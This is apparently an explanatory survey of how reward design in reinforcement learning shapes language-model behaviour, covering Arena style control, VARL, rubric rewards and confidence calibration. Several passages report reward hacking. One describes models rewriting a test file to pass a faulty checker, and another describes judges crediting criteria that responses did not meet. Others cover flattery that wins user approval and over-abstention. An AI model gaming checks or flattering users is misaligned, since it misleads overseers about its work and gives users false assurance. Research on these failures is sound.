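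Wang and colleagues used RLVR to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to predict user satisfaction. The user's rating was the known answer, and closer predictions earned a higher reward. The correlation between predictions and ratings rose from 0.27 to 0.41, and to 0.46 with an additional reward for interpreting individual actions correctly. A model trained with RLVR can therefore learn something about what users want if their ratings are part of the task.

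### Votes between two answers

In live preference voting, people seem to like long responses, which UXBench's users complained about. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that occasionally interrupts a conversation so the user can pick the better of two anonymous responses. A response 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

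Votes and complaints may differ because people give them in different situations. A voter compares two responses side by side, and the longer one may look more thorough, while someone who receives a single long response has to find the useful part. Longer responses may also contain more of what voters want. Users in the Chinese logs liked comprehensive detail but disliked redundancy.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, adjusts for this preference through style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the method. Each model has a strength $\beta$, and the chance that model A beats model B is

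$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ measures the difference in style between the two responses, and $\gamma$, which Arena estimates from the votes, measures how much that difference affects voters' choices. For length, $z$ is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total. A 20-token difference gives about 0.02 for responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 20 and 40. Arena adds similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. The resulting model strengths are estimates of how the models would compare if their responses had the same length and formatting.

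When Arena introduced this control in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect. In LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the coefficient for length was 0.238, about eight times the coefficient for headings (0.029). When that analysis also controlled for emotional tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while Claude 3.7 rose.

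Scale AI's rankings changed in a similar way in September 2025, when it controlled for length, formatting and loading time together.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, extended thinking | 2 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, extended thinking | 7 | 8 |

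The Claude models appear twice because Scale AI tested each with and without extended thinking, which lets a model reason for longer before it responds. Voters preferred the thinking versions on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to affect the overall ranking. Most prompts were conversational, and only 16% involved coding or reasoning. Reasoning effort also had a small effect in UXBench. Like that result, this one is limited as evidence about RLVR because both versions of each model had the same training.

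The control for loading time makes this comparison harder to interpret. Voters tended to prefer responses that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with careful thought. But if longer reasoning produced better responses, adjusting for the wait would understate the improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with controlling for length, since a step-by-step explanation can make a response both longer and better.

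Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking has been shown without style control by default since August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models. Voters in these comparisons favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena now corrects for both biases.

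Companies can also influence the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few providers had tested several private versions of a model on the site and could withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. If a company publishes only the best of many noisy scores, that score tends to overstate how much people prefer the model.

In June 2026, Arena added a ranking for agents that uses people's behaviour during a task, such as whether they download the resulting file, try again or express disapproval. One of its measures originally gave credit when a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Arena changed this in September because a model that made no mistakes received no credit. The company gave no figures when it said that users needed to correct the newest frontier models less often than other models, but people would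 notice such an improvement.

### From a good answer to a good outcome

None of these studies measured what users achieved with the answers. A University of Oxford trial came closer by having members of the public use chatbots to work through medical scenarios. People using the models did not do well on the scenarios, even though the models did well on their own.

A chatbot's medical knowledge helps people only if they mention the right symptoms and recognise the good advice in the reply. A test that gives the model the whole scenario and marks its answer doesn't measure whether people can do either. The models in the trial predate the widespread use of RLVR, so the gap between a model's medical knowledge and the help its users get must have other causes too.

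## Rewards for qualities that a program cannot check

If the reward causes a fault in a model's responses, changing the reward should reduce the fault. Experiments that reward qualities a program cannot check therefore test this explanation as well as try to correct the fault. They are imperfect tests because most also give the model something new, such as examples of human work, and because a change in training can reduce a fault that the original reward did not cause.

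### Rewarding work that looks human

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used human examples to supply what a checker leaves out. Their method, VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), trains two models together. One, the generator, responds to prompts. The other, the discriminator, tries to tell the generator's responses from human ones. A training step goes as follows:

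1. The generator writes eight responses to each prompt, and a checker accepts or rejects each one.
2. The discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a person wrote the response.
3. A response that passes the checker earns $D$ as its reward, and one that fails earns 0. GRPO updates the generator.
4. The discriminator trains on human responses and the generator's correct ones in equal numbers, so it learns to spot whatever still gives the generator away.

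For a given kind of response, an ideal discriminator's estimate is

$$D=\frac{h}{h+m}$$

where $h$ is how common that kind is among human responses and $m$ is how common it is among the generator's. Suppose 75% of human bug fixes are small patches and 25% are complete rewrites, while the generator's correct fixes show the opposite pattern. A correct patch then earns 0.75 and a correct rewrite earns 0.25. In a group of eight correct fixes with two patches, the mean reward is 0.375, so training favours the patches and discourages the rewrites. With a correctness-only reward, the model would have learned nothing from this group. As the generator's mix approaches the human one, both rewards approach 0.5 and the pressure fades.

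For the bug-fixing experiment, Damani and colleagues collected 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming contests, each with tests and a human fix. The discriminator received the code without the reasoning trace. VARL raised accuracy on 500 new programs from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as the human ones. RLVR reached similar accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite programs from scratch despite instructions in the prompt not to. Supervised fine-tuning on the human fixes produced small edits that often didn't work.

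One program had two faults. It stored the result of a Python command that sorts a list but returns nothing, and it used `^` for powers, which means something else in Python. The fine-tuned model corrected only the second fault. The VARL model corrected both and changed nothing else. The RLVR model replaced the whole program with another incorrect one.

The RLVR and VARL runs started from the same model and used the same tests, so accuracy did not require the large rewrites. They happened because the reward did not depend on the size of the edit. This is good evidence for the explanation, but edit size is a narrow quality. Nobody asked programmers which fixes they preferred, and contest programs are short and rarely need maintenance. A small edit is easier to review, but it can also preserve a bad design.

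No program can check a story's quality, so in the second experiment a language model acted as the checker by comparing each generated story with a human one from Reddit. A different and stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final test. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better on this measure but produced far less variety. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. A reader might not mind this in one story but would notice it across ten. VARL's stories still lost most comparisons with human ones, and no people rated them.

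The third experiment used a deliberately faulty checker. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, for example making 56 from 2, 29 and 54 (54 ÷ 2 + 29). It returned its solution and a test file that it was supposed to leave unchanged. The checker ran whatever test file the model returned, so the model could pass by rewriting the test.

VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model passed by tampering with the test only about 1% of the time. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the examples and then applied RLVR, the tampering rate was above 96%. Adding a KL penalty didn't help, probably because a tampered file can share most of its text with an untampered one and so incur little penalty. With VARL, tampering rose around step 30 and then fell back, which fits the idea that the discriminator had learned to recognise it. The examples in this task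 came from the language model o4-mini, and a tenth of them involved tampering. VARL trains a model towards the behaviour most common in its examples, so it could teach tampering if most of them included it.

### What human examples cannot supply

A discriminator rewards typical answers, which may not be good. If most textbook solutions skip steps, a correct solution that skips them gets a higher reward than one that includes them. A language model might be able to explain a point more patiently than most people would, but this method would lower its reward for doing so.

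Human examples also can't teach a model to suit its reader unless they were written for different readers. A proof written for mathematicians doesn't show how to explain the same result to a child. The discriminator can also judge text by something superficial instead of the qualities that matter. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the generator's stories fluctuated widely during training. Damani and colleagues avoided this by giving it summaries of each story's plot, style and tone, but this meant they had to decide in advance which qualities it should compare.

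When the researchers removed the checker and rewarded only the discriminator's estimate of resemblance, the code fixes stayed small but accuracy did not improve.

### Grading against a rubric

Developers can also base the reward on a rubric. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model such as GPT-4o or o3-mini wrote a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, usually with a reference answer to work from. The rubrics averaged seven or eight criteria, which the model labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). During training, an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, decided which criteria each response met. The reward is the weighted share of them:

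$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. In another version, the judge reads the rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10.

One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer is to start with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shows how three invented responses score on the rubric for this question. Response A gives only the dose of 150. Response B gives the same dose and explains it. Response C calculates 780 and recommends the full amount without a warning.

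| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | No | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says what the blood results indicate | 0.3 | No | No | No |
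| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.32 |

A checker that looked only for the dose would give A and B the same reward. The rubric gives B far more, which is what a student or a nurse who needs to understand the dose would want. But it gives A and C nearly the same reward, although C's advice is dangerous. The fourth criterion has two parts, and C meets only the first. If a lenient judge gives C credit for the whole criterion, C's reward rises to 0.45, which is higher than the reward for A, the safe answer.

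Gunjal and colleagues tested their approach on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
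| Rubric written by doctors | 34.8% |

A good reference answer seems to have mattered about as much as having a rubric. In a separate comparison, rubrics with only the essential criteria led to a score of 34.9%, and full rubrics to 37.2%. Labelling the criteria by importance did not help, since the score was 38.8% without labels. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, worked worse than rubrics written for each question.

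These experiments compared rubrics only with other judge-based rewards, so they don't show whether rubrics work better than a correctness-only reward. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test, so some of the gain could come from the model learning which flaws that judge overlooks. The relative gain over using the judge's overall rating as the reward was up to 31% on HealthBench, but up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions where a judge's leniency matters much less.

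### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

Later work by some of the same Scale AI researchers supports that suspicion. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit and asked three leading models whether the responses really met them.

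| Training judge | Field | New credits that all three models rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward kept rising after real progress had stopped. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still improving when training ended. The most common error, in 36% of the cases, was to credit a criterion with several parts when the response met only some of them, as in response C. In other cases the judge credited something the response had only implied, or accepted a related point instead of the one the criterion required.

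A better judge solved only part of the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, but strong judges who compared the responses without seeing a rubric preferred the model from before training. The gains were mostly in completeness, on criteria that require a response to include something, while factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. These judges were also language models, whose preferences can differ from users', but the result is consistent with UXBench, where verbosity was the most common cause of dissatisfaction.

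A rubric can thus repeat the original problem. The model learns to satisfy seven criteria instead of one, and qualities the rubric leaves out can still get worse. Developers can add criteria when new faults appear. According to Scale AI's conference talk *New Frontier of AI*, rubrics revised during training by comparing the model's outputs work better than fixed ones written by people, though the talk's abstract gives no figures.

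### Ways of combining correctness with quality

Developers who want both correct and readable answers have to decide how much one counts against the other. The simplest way is a weighted sum,

$$R=c+wq$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $q$ is a quality score between 0 and 1, and $w$ is its weight. Suppose a correct but curt answer has a quality score of 0.2 and a pleasant but wrong one has 0.9. With a weight of 1, the correct answer earns 1.2 and the wrong one 0.9. With a weight of 2, the correct answer earns 1.4 and the wrong one 1.8, so training would favour the pleasant mistake.

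With any weight below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. However, training raises the average reward, and a model can still increase that average by becoming less accurate. The table compares two hypothetical ways of answering the same questions under three rewards.

| | Careful | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 80% | 65% |
| Quality score | 0.3 | 0.9 |
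| Average reward: correctness + 0.5 × quality | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Average reward: correctness × quality | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Average reward: correctness × (1 + 0.2 × quality) | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The second reward, like VARL, uses a correctness gate, so a wrong answer earns nothing, however pleasant it is. The pleasant style still earns more on average, even though its accuracy is 15 points lower. The third reward also has a gate but adds only a small bonus for quality, so the more accurate style earns more.

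The right reward depends on what the quality score measures. If the score is the chance that a reader can use a correct answer, then multiplying correctness by quality gives the share of answers that are useful, and the pleasant style does serve people better. If the score measures only how pleasant an answer is, the model has lost accuracy for very little benefit.

The scale of the quality score also matters. Damani and colleagues considered rewarding correct answers with the logarithm of $D/(1-D)$ instead of $D$ itself. A correct answer with a $D$ of 0.2 would receive about −1.39, while a wrong answer would receive 0, so the model could get a higher reward by answering incorrectly. They also tried adding $D$ to the checker's reward instead of multiplying the two. The sum and the product worked about equally well in bug fixing. The sum did worse on the number task with the faulty checker,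 because a model that tampered with the test still received the checker's point even when the discriminator detected the tampering.

A gate is useful only where a checker exists, but developers can use different rewards for different prompts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey of rubrics, describes work in which using a checker for questions with known answers and a rubric for open-ended ones gave better results than using either alone.

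Training in separate stages avoids having to choose a weight. DeepSeek-AI kept preference rewards for the end of R1's training, and Kim and Lee trained a translator after the solver. But a later stage can undo the effects of an earlier one. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on human stories, then trained it with the judge's reward alone. A stronger KL penalty preserved more of the human style but limited the gains in win rate. Even with the strongest penalty they tried, the stories were less human-like than VARL's.

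### Paying for honest confidence

A program cannot tell from one answer whether 70% was the right level of confidence. It can, however, apply a reward that honesty maximises on average. In an earlier paper, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$ along with each answer, and used the reward

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

A correct answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one given with the same confidence earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer earns −0.01. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, it earns 0.36 on average by saying 60% and 0.20 by saying 100%. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average when it states $p$ as its confidence, so it also earns more by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

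The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several passages, and removed some of the relevant passages so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested whether asking the model to reason about its uncertainty would be enough without a new reward.

| Reward in training | Asked to reason about uncertainty | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
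| Correctness only | No | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness only | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 |
| Correctness and confidence | No | 61.7% | 0.09 |
| Correctness and confidence | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 |

This experiment comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of the reward. Asking the model trained for correctness alone to think more barely reduced its overconfidence, while changing the reward removed most of it and lowered accuracy by about one point. The comparison isn't perfect, because the first model had not practised stating its confidence during training.

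The starting model was already overconfident on these questions, with an error of 0.53, so RLVR did not cause the overconfidence there. On six other sets of questions, RLVR raised the average error slightly, from 0.40 to 0.46, while the confidence reward lowered it to 0.21. An error of 0.21 is still large, so users have reason to be wary of the model's stated confidence on unfamiliar topics.

Giving the confidence term too much weight can make a deliberately wrong answer earn more than an honest attempt. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubled this term in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. An honest model with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 50%. With a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero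 confidence earns 0.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a similar set of questions with missing passages. With the doubled term, accuracy on the hard questions was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for a correctness-only reward and 20.3% for the original balance. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Many users would prefer that to a guess with a 30% chance of being right, but the model also stopped answering questions it could have answered correctly. The effect varied between question sets. On one mathematics set where ordinary RLVR solved about half of the easy problems, accuracy with the doubled term fell to almost zero, while on another it hardly changed.

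A reward can also make it worthwhile for a model to abstain. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. In its experiments, an ordinary reward for correctness soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while the three-level reward preserved it. This is direct evidence that the ordinary reward caused the drop in abstention in those models.

However, the three-level reward can make a model abstain so often that it is of little use, even though it makes few mistakes. Suppose a model gives six wrong answers to a question and abstains twice. The mean reward is −0.75, so GRPO gives each abstention an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. *KARL* (2026) found that many groups early in training contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the model can learn to abstain before it has learned to answer. Once all the responses to a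 question are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the model gets no training signal to try answering again.

### Length and flattery

Judges and preference reward models introduce their own biases into training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists preferences for long responses and sycophancy among the biases that a model can exploit to raise its reward.

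In *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Liang, Li and colleagues describe a user who asked for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition to save the television series *The Exorcist*. One response ran to 688 words and argued that a work of fiction can't literally be saved. Another was a 58-word appeal. People rated the long response 1 out of 5 and the short one 4, but a preference reward model scored the long one higher, at 0.37 against 0.22. Training with that reward would have taught the model to ignore the word limit.

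The bias isn't inevitable. Liang and colleagues trained a much smaller reward model on human ratings of responses paired with reference answers, and it scored the short response 0.82 and the long one 0.45. They also tried a simpler reward that a program can compute exactly, the overlap in wording with a reference answer, but models trained on it received lower ratings than the original model.

Rewarding responses that please a judge can also make a model less truthful. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that training on a judge's general score increased the number of false claims in long answers. The researchers then rewarded a response only if another model found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, so extra length or a friendlier tone couldn't make up for an error. False claims became less common, and the general quality of responses didn't decline.

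Flattery is a particular risk when the reward depends on approval from the person who asked. Suppose a student says she thinks 51 is prime and asks whether she is right. A response that agrees and praises her may well get a thumbs-up, since she doesn't know that 51 is 3 × 17. A checker with the correct answer would give that response no reward. Laboratories adopted correctness-only rewards partly to avoid rewarding flattery, and they can keep this protection while rewarding clear explanations if they do so only when the answer is correct. But if she asks whether her short story is any good, there is no known answer to check, and praise may receive a higher reward than useful criticism.
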